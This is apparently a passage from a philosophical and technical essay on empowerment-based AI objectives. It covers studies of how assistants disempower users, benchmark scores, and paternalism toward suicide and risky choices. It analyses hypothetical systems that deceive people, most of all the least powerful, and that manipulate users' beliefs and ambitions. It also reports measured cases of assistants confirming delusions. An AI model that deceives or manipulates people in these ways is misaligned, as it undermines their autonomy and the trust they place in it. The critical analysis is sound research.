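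The preface to a later reissue of the book gives two reasons why satisfying such preferences isn't enough. First, if people adapted to everything, whatever anyone did would satisfy them, and their preferences would be no guide to what to do. Second, it seems plain that the fox would have been better off with the grapes. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, builds a similar idea into a model of markets that include AI systems. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that welfare depends on both what people consume and the conditions in which they form their preferences, so satisfying a want that someone else has induced need not count for as much as satisfying one's own.

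A measure of options has a clear advantage over a measure of satisfaction here, because an assistant that aimed to satisfy a person's wants could succeed by lowering them, while one that aimed to widen her options would have to give her more to choose from. Elster also pointed out that if a person is free both to do something and not to do it, necessity can't have shaped her wish to do it. Having both options therefore rules out one way of losing autonomy, provided she knows about them.

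Often she doesn't. Suppose an assistant keeps telling a young woman that people like her don't get into medical school. The school would in fact admit her, so her options haven't changed. After a year she sincerely believes that she never wanted to be a doctor. Goal-based power would fall during that year, because even if she wanted to be a doctor, she would think it pointless to apply. Once somebody corrects her belief, the measure returns to its old value, although her ambition may be gone for good. (People also give up ambitions deliberately, as a climber might after an injury, and Elster distinguished such character planning from sour grapes. To an outsider the two can look the same.)

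### False beliefs that give people more power

Heitzig and Potham admit that their system might mislead people about one another. For example, two fishers share a lake, and each would take more than his share unless he thought the other would cut his nets in return. Neither would actually do this. If both know that, they empty the lake, and each is left with one attainable goal, or 0 bits. If the AI system convinces each of them that the other is vengeful, the fish survive and each man can attain two goals, or 1 bit. Neither ever tests the belief, so neither learns that it is false.

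As a remedy, they suggest adding a term to the system's reward that penalises the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what its own model of them predicts. They would measure the gap by the Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities agree. The penalty would discourage the system from lying and give it a reason to share what it knows.

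Even with the penalty, the system would sometimes deceive people, because the gain in reward could exceed the penalty. With the weights set to 1 again, a person with I bits of power subtracts 2⁻ᴵ from the system's reward. Raising a fisher from 0 bits to 1 improves the reward by 0.5, while raising a better-off person from 2 bits to 3 improves it by only 0.125. If the penalty for a false belief were 0.3, the system would lie to the fisher and tell the better-off person the truth. The formula gives extra weight to people with little power, so the system would gain the most reward by deceiving them.

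Some lies would also escape the penalty because the expectations they create come true. For example, two neighbours might each repair half of a flood wall if they expected the other to repair the rest. If the system falsely tells each of them that the other has already promised to do so, both do the work. Their beliefs about each other's behaviour are then correct, so there is no gap to penalize. Where the system's model of people is wrong, the penalty would encourage it to give people the same mistaken beliefs. The penalty also covers only beliefs about behaviour, so it would not discourage the messages that changed which job the woman wanted.

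### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied how often AI assistants affect people in these ways by looking for signs of it in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. The conversations all came from a single week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant might disempower her by persuading her that the forest is scrubland, pressuring her to rank jobs above wildlife against her own values, or drafting a public comment that misstates her position.

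This definition doesn't depend on what options a person has. Sharma and colleagues write that a prisoner can be empowered within his situation. By their test, the man in the pit could be too, as long as he knows where he is and scratches his ear when he wants to. They don't count losing a skill as a loss of empowerment unless the person needs that skill to understand the world or to judge and act by her own values. Someone who has satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars hasn't lost any empowerment in this sense, but the man who no longer understands his finances may well have.

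Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers looked mainly for disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of the three harms. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one graded the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

The most common severe form was severe potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, an assistant might confirm someone's delusion about a government plot. The severe forms for value judgments and actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers use for illustration, 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations.

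About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 5% on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. Some users asked for message after message to send to a partner and appeared to send them word for word.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently acted on false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me", which is close to what Frankfurt's addict might say.

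Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down to see whether users minded. For each of the three harms, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average where there were signs that someone had actually come to believe something false. It was well below average where people had acted against their values, probably because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for.

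So a user's approval is poor evidence that an assistant has left her autonomy intact, and training on approval could make matters worse. The researchers tested one preference model, a program that scores answers as a stand-in for human judgment during training. On 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of such answers by much. (Approval was also the main evidence in favour of the coding assistant that stops early, though coding is where this problem seems smallest.)

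These rates are rough estimates. The larger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still often disagree about whether a case was moderate or severe. The researchers couldn't follow people from one conversation to the next, so they missed anyone who later regretted a decision and never told Claude, and the rates of actual harm are probably too low. The rates of potential harm may be too high, because someone who asks for a script may be happy to delegate. The approval figures come only from people who chose to leave a rating, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same question. Users of other assistants may also differ from Claude's.

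### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests what assistants do when a user's agency is at stake. It defines agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, and a second model graded the replies of 25 assistants. The table shows the average scores, where 100% means the grader found no fault.

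| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Helps a user act on an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, without steering them towards money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in a passage the user sends | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to a user who has asked the assistant to make it | 39.2% |
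| Encourage learning | Guides a student who has asked not to be told the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser, and explains why | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user has left out | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. The order was very different on important decisions, where Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Newer models did not always do better. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. But on clarifying questions, four of the latest models scored between 62% and 81%, while twelve older ones scored under 10%. The newest models in the study date from summer 2025, so later assistants may behave differently.

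Every test was a single message in English, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as a target. They also had 468 people grade some of the replies. Each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The grading model agreed better with the average person, at 0.58. People seem to have rather different ideas of what supporting someone's agency involves.

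### The case for a plain count

Someone who prefers to count options could cite that disagreement as support. Suppose a tired user asks an assistant to choose between two flats, and it tells her to decide for herself. By the benchmark's standard, the assistant has supported her agency, but it hasn't done what she asked. If it had named a flat, she could still have ignored the advice. Sharma and colleagues also include tarot readings among the ways an assistant may distort a user's beliefs, but a user who believes in tarot would presumably disagree.

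Philosophers also disagree about what autonomy requires. *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy* (Walsh, 2023) calls the concept contested, partly because of the "deferential housewife", a woman who willingly puts her husband's wishes before her own. She may be autonomous if autonomy requires only the right kind of reflection, but not if it also rules out certain values. Walsh suggests that deference can be compatible with autonomy when we consider a life over time. An assistant that took the stricter view would have to treat the woman's stated values as a sign that she lacks autonomy, whereas one that counted her options could keep other ways of life open to her without judging the one she has.

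Even Raz's condition on options is disputed. He held that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good, so bad options add nothing to its value. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that this is too strong, and Wall argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. Heitzig and Potham add the practical worry that an AI system working from people's values would apparently need an even deeper understanding of the world than one working from their goals.

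These are good reasons for caution about letting an assistant decide whose values are authentic. They don't show that a plain count is neutral, since somebody still has to choose the list of outcomes, and a measure that gives the same score before and after manipulation treats manipulation as harmless. An assistant can also avoid the most contested judgments to some extent. It needs no theory of the authentic self to refrain from swapping the labels on two contracts or inventing a neighbour's promise, though it would need something closer to one to recognize what is wrong with weeks of true but carefully chosen messages about how much her new employer is counting on her.

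## Self-destructive and irreversible choices

A person can use one of her options to end all the others. Suppose a woman has eight things she could do this year, which gives her 3 bits of power. For this year only, an AI system could offer her a ninth option, a drug that would kill her. With nine possible outcomes, she would have log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, this year. The system predicts a 5% chance that she will take the drug. Without it, she can expect 3 bits a year for another 40 years.

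A system that considers only this year counts a gain of 0.17 bits and supplies the drug. If it also considers next year, it expects to lose 0.15 bits, which is less than the gain, so it still supplies the drug. With one more year, the expected loss rises to 0.30 bits and it refuses. Over all 40 years, the expected loss is 5% of 3 × 40, or 6 bits. An addictive drug that left her with 1 bit a year would give the same pattern, with an expected loss of 4 bits over the same period.

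Her reasons make no difference to either system. The 5% might describe a healthy woman who has a very bad month now and then, or a woman with a painful disease who has thought about dying for years and usually decides to carry on.

### The coma pill

Heitzig and Potham expect a system that maximizes their measure to provide the means of self-harm only if it believes the person will most probably not use them. They offer this as a hypothesis in the 2026 paper, without formal analysis. Their 2025 version contains a toy model of it, in which the system can give someone a pill that would put her into a permanent coma. While she is awake, she can attain a certain number of goals. In the coma, the only goal she attains is staying alive, so she has 0 bits. At each step while she has the pill, there is a fixed chance that she takes it.

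The table shows the highest chance per step at which the system would still supply the pill. The values assume that the formula's weights for inequality are set to 1 and that she would reliably enter the coma if she wanted to.

| Weight of each step relative to the one before | 2 other attainable goals | 10 other goals | 100 other goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present counts) | any chance | any chance | any chance |
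| 0.5 | 33% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 3.7% | 0.11% | 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 0.34% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

Heitzig and Potham give the figure in the bottom right corner, about one in a million, and "most probably not" understates it. The differences between columns are more troubling than those between rows. A patient system would accept a risk about 3,300 times higher for someone with two other goals than for someone with a hundred, because the first person has less power to lose. It would prefer to widen that person's options, but where it couldn't, it would give the pill most readily to people whom poverty, illness or isolation had left with the fewest alternatives. Some disability campaigners object to assisted dying because they believe the law would treat their lives as worth less, and a system like this would make something close to that judgement part of its calculations.

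The result also depends on how the system's model of the world represents death. In the 2026 version, with one person, no discount and the weights at 1, each year at I bits adds 2⁻ᴵ to a total that the system tries to keep low. If a woman lives 40 more years at 3 bits and then dies, which adds one year at 0 bits, the total is 40 × ⅛ + 1 = 6. If she dies after one year and the model counts her at 0 bits for the other 40, the total is ⅛ + 40 = 40.125. But if the model stops counting her after one year at 0 bits, the total is ⅛ + 1 = 1.125, so the system would rank her early death above the longer life. Designers can prevent this by continuing to count people after they die, as the coma model in effect does, but the system then has a strong reason to oppose almost any early death.

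### Assisted dying, dangerous sport and refusal of treatment

A patient who has three months to live and can still do four things has 2 bits of empowerment. Access to a lethal drug would add a fifth option and raise this to 2.32 bits this month. If she took the drug at the end of the month, she would lose 2 bits in each of the two remaining months. A system that valued all three months equally would supply the drug only if the chance that she would take it were below 8%. Patients who want the drug mainly for the reassurance of having it might qualify. A patient who had decided to take it would not, and the firmer her decision, the stronger the system's reason to refuse. Laws that permit assisted dying, by contrast, usually require evidence that the wish is settled.

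As an example of dangerous sport, suppose that the ninth option in the first example is to climb a mountain, and the woman will certainly go if she can. If she has 120 bits ahead of her, the system would allow the climb if the risk of death were below about 0.14%. If she were 70, with ten years ahead of her, it would allow a risk of up to 0.57%. It's not absurd to let older people take greater risks with their lives. However, the limit is the same for someone who has organized her life around mountains as for someone who agreed to the trip at a party.

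Refusal of treatment differs because the person asks only to be left alone. Suppose a man with an infected leg would have 2.5 bits a year for 20 years after an amputation, and 3 bits for one year without it. The far-sighted system compares 50 bits with 3 and looks for a way to get him into surgery. A short-sighted one would protect his right to refuse, but only because a choice between two outcomes is worth a bit, and it would stop protecting that right once he had chosen. In medicine, doctors must generally respect a competent adult's refusal even if they expect her to die of it, but nobody is obliged to grant a request for a lethal drug. The formula can't represent that distinction because it compares actions only by the power they lead to.

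### Commitments that use up options

Most irreversible choices are not self-destructive. People marry, have children, join religious orders and spend ten years training as surgeons, and each of these choices rules out other lives they could have led.

Suppose a woman of 25 could enter any of 16 careers, each of which she is sure to reach in three steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an exponent of 2, her goal-based power is log₂(16 × 0.94), or 3.91 bits. Once she becomes a surgeon, the other 15 careers close, and her power falls to 0 bits if careers are the only goals on the list. Becoming a surgeon raises that goal's contribution only from 0.94 to 1, so reaching a goal adds almost nothing to the measure. A system that maximized it would have her never choose a career, so that all 16 stayed within reach.

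Options expire if nobody takes them, so an AI that plans for the long term would let someone train as a surgeon if that left her with more power later. A surgeon can find work in most countries. Similarly, someone with a reliable spouse can attempt things that would be reckless alone. Cannell argues that an AI could serve people by increasing their long-term power. One critic on LessWrong mentioned tourists who seal themselves in a submarine and protesters who have themselves tied to a tree. Cannell replied that the tourists are converting one kind of power into another, because they pay money for knowledge and for a story that will make them better company.

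This reply is fair for many commitments, but it would have the system approve of a marriage to the extent that the marriage replaces the options it removes. People seldom marry for that reason, and part of what each spouse gets from the promise is that the other has given up the alternatives. Some vocations never replace the options they remove. A nun in an enclosed order has given up most of what she could do, and she didn't do it to gain greater power elsewhere.

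The critic wondered whether an AI could have one mode for empowering a person, another for helping her with a particular goal, and a component to detect when she meant to commit herself. He thought this would raise its own problems. Heitzig and Potham suggest a more gradual approach, in which the system starts out ignorant of people's goals, learns about them over time, and weights each goal by how likely the person is to have it. In the example, the system would favour the surgical training once it was more than 94% sure that she wanted to be a surgeon, which seems sensible. By the same rule, it would help someone to die once it was sure enough that she wanted to, so it would have to judge whether the wish was really hers.

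### Asking for confirmation

One modest safeguard is for the system to ask the person whether she meant her order. Heitzig and Potham prove that goal-based power can give a system a reason to ask. In their model, a person wants either A or B, but each answer she gives the system has some chance of being wrong. Before she says anything, the system fixes how many confirmations it will require. It acts if she confirms her order every time, and otherwise the procedure starts again. Each answer takes one time step, and she values an outcome less the later it comes.

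With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, the figures are as follows.

| Confirmations after the order | Discounted chance that she gets what she wants | Chance that the system does the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.964 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.958 | 0.14% |
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.015% |

The best policy is therefore to take the order and ask her to confirm it once. In the 2025 version, the same numbers lead to asking twice. A second confirmation would prevent a few more errors, but it would also make her start again more often after a slip. Very error-prone people may get fewer questions because they're likely to fail to confirm a correct order. A system that maximized empowerment in the 2005 sense wouldn't ask for confirmation at all, because that measure doesn't account for mistakes.

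The proof assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. That is reasonable for a slip of the finger, but someone who requests a lethal drug in a moment of despair will probably still be in despair ten seconds later, when the system prompts her to confirm. If her second answer always matches her first, the confirmation prevents no mistakes and only adds a delay. To prevent choices made in a temporary mood, the system would have to delay confirmation until the mood had passed, perhaps for weeks.

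The proof also assumes that the system gives no weight to the future and considers only how much power the person has at the moment of the order. Heitzig and Potham say in the 2025 version that a more patient system would ask more often, because she keeps the power to decide for as long as it delays an irreversible act.

The system could ask much more often if the choice between A and B is permanent, so that she has up to 1 bit before the system acts and 0 bits afterwards. If the system discounts at 0.99 too, with its weights at 1, the best policy under the same formulas is to ask for seven confirmations. She would answer correctly all eight times in only 43% of attempts, and the process would take about 19 steps on average, compared with 2.4 when the system asks once. If the model instead ends as soon as the system obeys, as it does in the proof, a patient system would obey at once without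 asking, because every further step would add to the total it minimizes. So the theorem supports asking once for choices with no important later consequences, but the choices in this section do have such consequences.

### Suicide, drugs and safety fences

One commenter objected to Cannell's proposal by imagining its best case. After 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, she decides she has had enough and tries to reduce her power to zero. Cannell answered that an AI devoted solely to her power would predictably not want her ever to give up. He added that by then she might be powerful enough for its wishes not to matter, and that an AI concerned with humanity's total power might accept some suicides because they would barely lower the total. The commenter thought the AI's designers would have failed if she had to overpower it or bargain with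 it to get something she might validly want. She also pointed out that the AI would resist any step that left her with less power than she could have, even if the step left her well above zero.

Another critic described someone who wants to die, can't, and feels steadily worse. Cannell accepted the importance of the case but drew the opposite conclusion. He thinks that any fully aligned AI would prevent suicide, so the fact that an empowering AI would do so counts in its favour. He gave several arguments:

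- A cosmic ray gives a happy man called Bob a small tumour that makes him suicidal. The earlier Bob would have wanted someone to prevent this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure.
- Among all the possible versions of Bob, the suicidal ones prefer worlds without themselves and the happy ones prefer worlds with themselves. An AI can satisfy both by bringing about more happy Bobs and fewer suicidal ones.
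- As people become better at foreseeing and steering the future, they will care more about the long term, and the long term favours staying alive.
- Most people would rather that others did not kill themselves, and once enough people's preferences have been combined, even a weak preference of this kind will prevail.

The first argument is convincing in Bob's case, because the tumour has distorted his judgement and a cure exists. Many suicidal crises also pass. But the argument depends on there being a cure. Cannell says that nearly everyone would choose to end their suffering without dying if they had that option, and a patient with an incurable disease doesn't have it. The second argument also works only if an AI can change which Bob exists, and it doesn't help a Bob who is already suffering. The prediction in the last argument may be true, but the argument would let strangers' mild preferences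 determine whether a person may end her own life.

One critic observed that people constantly give up options to avoid accidents. They put fences beside stairs, restrict the sale of some dangerous drugs and design electrical sockets that hide the live wires. Cannell replied that these measures increase power over the long term, because death, disability and addiction take away far more than a fence does. The critic answered that this is true only of people who make mistakes. A perfectly rational person would never fall down the stairs, so a fence could only get in her way. To approve of the fence, he argued, an AI would need a model of human irrationality, which he considered most of the difficulty of alignment. Cannell disagreed, saying that for a child who doesn't understand the fence, the AI should calculate her power using its own, better model of the world instead of hers.

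The critic was right about the mathematics. An open staircase can't reduce empowerment in the 2005 sense, however well the AI understands gravity, because the child could always decide not to fall. To favour the fence, the AI needs a model of her mistakes which predicts that she might fall anyway. The 5% in the first example is the same kind of prediction, but it doesn't show whether taking the drug would be a mistake. The AI would have to judge whether a choice is a mistake to treat a toddler on the stairs differently from an adult who has decided to die.

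### Mill and Feinberg on paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI systems that aim at human flourishing, asks when such a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her longer-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. It calls these questions underexplored. They are fairly new for AI, but philosophers have long argued about paternalism.

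John Stuart Mill discussed cases like these in *On Liberty* (1859). If someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there's no time to warn him, Mill thought that anyone could seize him and turn him back. This would hardly infringe his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk of harm, Mill thought that only the man himself can judge whether his reasons for crossing are good enough, so others should warn him and then let him go. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

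An AI that followed Mill would tell the climber the odds and then help her plan the route. It might also supply dangerous substances. Mill accepted warning labels on poisons, since no buyer could want to be ignorant of what he has bought, but he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate in every case. He regarded a ban on sales as an infringement of the buyer's liberty. If people relied on an AI for most of what they got, it could therefore interfere with their liberty a great deal just by refusing to supply things. Mill also argued that a tax meant solely to make alcohol harder to get differs only in degree from a ban, and he might have said the same of an AI that repeatedly asks for confirmation before it helps.

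One of Mill's arguments sounds much more like the far-sighted system. He held that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. "It is not freedom", he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." He reasoned that we normally respect a person's choice out of regard for his liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty, and his staying a slave is no longer evidence that he finds slavery bearable.

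Mill's argument against slavery contracts, that giving up all one's later choices can never count as a use of freedom, seems also to justify preventing suicide, and perhaps discouraging women from becoming nuns. He did say that his reasons applied far beyond slavery, but also that the necessities of life limit them everywhere. Part of the case against slavery is that a slave may come to hate the master he lives under, which doesn't apply to suicide because a dead person isn't held anywhere against her will. The remedy is also narrow, since the law only declines to enforce the contract and a man remains free to work for someone without pay for as long as he likes. An AI could do the same by refusing to help hold people to such bargains, without stopping them from living as they choose.

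The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's distinction between people who know what they are doing and people who don't. Soft paternalism, which he defended in *Harm to Self* (1986), permits interference with a dangerous choice only when the choice is not substantially voluntary, or when temporary interference is needed to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism permits interference even when the choice is fully informed and voluntary. Feinberg also wanted stronger evidence that a choice is voluntary when the harm would be greater or harder to reverse.

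A soft paternalist AI would withhold the drug from Bob and from anybody in a crisis, and try to get them help. It would make the terminally ill patient wait while it checked that she understood her condition, that nobody was pressuring her and that her wish was stable, and then it would stop preventing her from acting. The wait gives a mood time to pass, which the confirmation model does not. The weakness is that somebody has to set the standard for a voluntary choice. If the AI treats all wishes to die as symptoms, soft paternalism forbids exactly what hard paternalism does. Cannell's remark that suffering causes suicidal thinking comes close to treating them all this way.

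The far-sighted system behaves like a hard paternalist in most of these cases, which is odd because its measure doesn't depend on what is good for people. But a hard paternalist who believed that a patient's last weeks would bring only pain could conclude that she was better off without them, while the system could favor that outcome only if she would have no power during those weeks.

### Self-binding

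People sometimes ask others to interfere with them. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster took as his model Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He orders the crew in advance to ignore whatever he says while the song lasts. The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern cases, including a clinic where people addicted to cocaine could deposit a letter confessing to their drug use. If a random test found cocaine, the clinic would post the letter to someone whose opinion or authority the patient feared.

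Such arrangements always reduce empowerment in the 2005 sense when it is measured only a short way ahead, but they can increase goal-based power. The man who kept opening a video app on evenings when he meant to read had 0.40 bits of goal-based power with the app and would have 1 bit without it, so a system that maximized goal-based power would lock the app. Cannell similarly argues that someone who restricts her own future access to an addictive drug can end up with more power.

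But the measure would lock the man's app whether or not he asked, and his contented brother's too. On Elster's and Schelling's accounts, the request makes the difference. An AI that respected self-binding would leave the brother's app alone, lock the man's if he asked on Monday, and refuse to unlock it when he changed his mind on Tuesday night.

This gives the earlier self authority over the later one, and Schelling doubted that the earlier self always deserves it. One of his examples is a woman who asks her doctor before she gives birth to withhold anaesthetic even if she begs for it during labour. It's far from obvious that her earlier decision should override what she asks for when she is in pain. People can also bind themselves at their worst moments, as when someone in a deep depression tells her assistant to block every call from her friends for a year. An AI could require people to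 be calm when they make such arrangements, let the arrangements expire after a set time, and accept cancellations after a delay of, say, three days. That delay would outlast most cravings, but it wouldn't help the woman in labour, who would give birth before it ended.

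## Helping one person at another's expense

Much of what an AI system does for one person changes what somebody else can do. Suppose a manager and her colleague both like to use the office's only meeting room at ten o'clock. If both ask for it, the receptionist tosses a coin. On days when the colleague doesn't ask, the manager can have the room or leave it empty, which gives her 1 bit of empowerment. If the colleague always asks, the manager's empowerment falls to 0.32 bits, although nothing about her has changed. She gets the room only half the times she asks, and an observer who sees the colleague in it can't tell whether she asked and lost or never asked. The colleague also has 0.32 bits, for the same reason. Then the manager gets an AI assistant that reserves the room at midnight and releases it only if she doesn't want it. She now has 1 bit and her colleague has none.

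The company could build another room, but some goods stay scarce however much people produce, because their value depends on having more or better than other people. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), and compared pursuing them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. If four equally good applicants want one job, each has a 25% chance. An assistant that makes one application twice as attractive raises that applicant's chance to 40% and lowers everyone else's to 20%. Once all four have such an assistant, each is back at 25%.

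A person's power can include power over other people. If the manager decides whether each of ten employees may take Friday off, she can bring about 2¹⁰ different outcomes, so her empowerment is 10 bits. She would get the same score from being able to switch each of ten lamps on or off. An assistant that maximized her empowerment would therefore have a reason to put more people under her authority. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power.

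### Game forms

One person's option set can't show how their freedom depends on other people's. Bervoets (2006), in *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context*, describes a man who walks in a forest every weekend until a new law lets his neighbours hunt there. He then stays at home for fear of being shot. The law took away none of his options, but he may well feel less free. In another example, a country that had allowed only traditional medicine lets its doctors practise modern medicine too. Patients gain no new options of their own, but they may live longer and do more.

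One could try to keep option sets by describing the options in more detail, so that a walk among hunters and a walk without them count as two options. Bervoets replies that this would wrongly suggest the man can choose between them, since his neighbours decide whether to hunt.

His alternative is to compare game forms. A game form lists the people involved, the actions open to each of them, and the outcome that follows from every combination of actions. It is a game without the players' preferences. Bervoets adds the preferences of the one person whose freedom is in question and proposes two rules for comparing that person's freedom in different game forms:

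- Max compares the best outcome that could happen in each.
- MaxMin compares the best outcome that the person can guarantee, whatever the others do.

Suppose a non-smoker can eat only at the town's one restaurant. He is glad when smokers can enjoy a cigarette or two, but he hates it when smoke fills the whole room. He counts as freer under Max if the restaurant has a smoking area than if it bans smoking, because another diner might smoke a little. He counts as less free under MaxMin, because the diner might smoke a great deal, and the most the non-smoker can do about it is sit in the non-smoking area.

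Bervoets derives each rule from a set of axioms, one of which is extreme. Max's extreme axiom is that extra options for other people never reduce your freedom, so the hunters count as harmless. MaxMin's is that such options never increase your freedom, so modern medicine counts for nothing, since the doctors could still choose to use only the old methods. Bervoets finds MaxMin more acceptable than Max but calls both unsatisfactory, and he suggests looking for rules that add up the value of every possible outcome. For a person who lives alone, both rules reduce to comparing the best options, so Jill, the graduate who wants to be an engineer, again gains nothing from a wide range of careers. MaxMin has a further problem if the list of actions is complete. The worst that a neighbour could do is nearly always terrible, so a peaceful society would score about the same as a violent one.

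Bervoets deliberately ignores what the neighbours want. If their tastes change and everyone's options stay the same, he sees no obvious reason why the man's freedom should change. Empowerment and goal-based power, by contrast, both depend on a prediction of what the neighbours will do. Before the hunters came, the man had 1 bit on either measure over a single weekend, because he could walk or stay at home. If he still goes out when he wants to and has a 1% chance of being shot, his goal-based power is 0.99 bits. If he is too frightened to go out even when he wants to, it is 0 bits. His empowerment stays at 1 bit in both cases, because he could still go, and anyone who saw the outcome would know whether he had gone.

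Actions can also change what other people are able to do later. Bervoets mentions a surgeon who restores a patient's ability to walk and a careless driver who takes that ability away from somebody else. His framework can't represent either case, because in it everyone acts once and at the same time. Heitzig and Potham's game form unfolds in steps and includes chance, so it can represent both.

### Power that nobody uses

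The choice between counting what other people could do and counting only what they will do matters most when someone has power over others but doesn't use it. Schmidt's *Does collective unfreedom matter?* discusses a case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Ten prisoners share a locked room. Any of them can pick up a key and leave, but the door will then close for good on the other nine. Nobody leaves. Each prisoner is apparently free to stay or leave, so a count of options gives each one 1 bit, the same as if all ten could walk out one after another. Cohen concluded that the prisoners are collectively unfree, even though each is individually free. He thought the same of workers under capitalism, since any one of them might leave the working class but they could not all do so.

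Schmidt agrees that something is wrong in the room, but he thinks individual freedom can account for it. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, in which one person dominates another's choice to the extent that he can interfere in it in ways the other does not control. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill. A friend who can visit your house doesn't dominate you, because you can shut the door, ask her to leave or call the police. A prisoner in Cohen's room has almost no such control, because he can stop the others from trapping him only by trapping them first.

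A simpler solution is to count people as free to do something only if they could all do it at once. The philosopher John Gray objected that this would make telephone users unfree, because a network can't carry everyone's calls at the same time. Schmidt's account avoids this result. Other callers could block your call only by acting together, which they are unlikely to do, so their power over you is very weak.

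A measure of empowerment based on predictions can miss domination entirely. If a model predicts with certainty that a master will never interfere, a slave with eight options each day has 3 bits of empowerment, the same as a free person with eight options. An assistant could give its user control over somebody else's bank account and record no loss for the account holder if it confidently predicted that the user would never touch the money.

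Goal-based power does better in Cohen's room, because Heitzig and Potham average other people's behaviour over all their possible goals. Suppose each prisoner is equally likely to want to leave or to stay, and everyone who wants to leave has the same chance of reaching the door first. A prisoner who wants to leave then succeeds 20% of the time. With an exponent of 2, each prisoner's power is log₂(1 + 0.2²), about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit if they could all walk out. The slave gets similar protection only if the goals listed for the master include cruel ones.

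Something similar happens when people share an account with an AI assistant. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of how assistants designed for one user affect other people, describes users who left out sensitive details, edited their prompts or deleted conversations because others on the account might read them. Some members did check the histories to see whether others were following rules. But people censored themselves because someone could look, so a system that predicted no one would look could easily underestimate how much the shared history affected them.

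### How an assistant can disempower a bystander

Yang and colleagues measure how much power a bystander loses, where a bystander is a person affected by an AI system working for someone else. Their examples include a nurse's robot that gets in a patient's way and a programmer's assistant that changes shared infrastructure and breaks other people's work. In these cases, the assistant may treat the bystander as part of the surroundings.

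Their definition compares two assistants in the same world. They add up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, with a small discount, and call the expected total J. The bystander disempowerment that a trained assistant causes is

D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

and the assistant has disempowered the bystander if D is greater than zero. In the office, suppose that the reference assistant would have left the coin toss in place. Over five days, the colleague's total would then have been 5 × 0.32, or 1.6 bits. With the midnight reservations it is zero, so D is 1.6 bits, ignoring the small discount.

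This definition differs from a measure of which states of the world remain possible. Suppose the manager's assistant gives the colleague a room every morning and chooses which one. Over a month she sits in every room in the building, so a measure of reachable states would show no loss. But none of her actions affects where she sits, so her effective empowerment over her room is zero. The definition also differs from measures of harm that compare how well off people are, because she may be perfectly happy with the rooms she gets and still have no empowerment over them.

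The paper's main theorem concerns actions that increase the user's power and reduce the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do. Suppose the trained assistant takes ten more such actions than the reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's power by at least 0.3 bits, for a total loss of at least 3 bits. If everything else the assistant does differently gives her back at most 2 bits, she ends up with less power than before. This is close to simple arithmetic, since she loses overall when her losses exceed her gains, and it doesn't predict when an assistant will behave this way. It does draw attention to what the assistant actually does, as well as what it could do. If a building has a door that the assistant could close to its user's advantage, the bystander loses power only if the assistant closes it often enough.

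### Four hundred grid worlds

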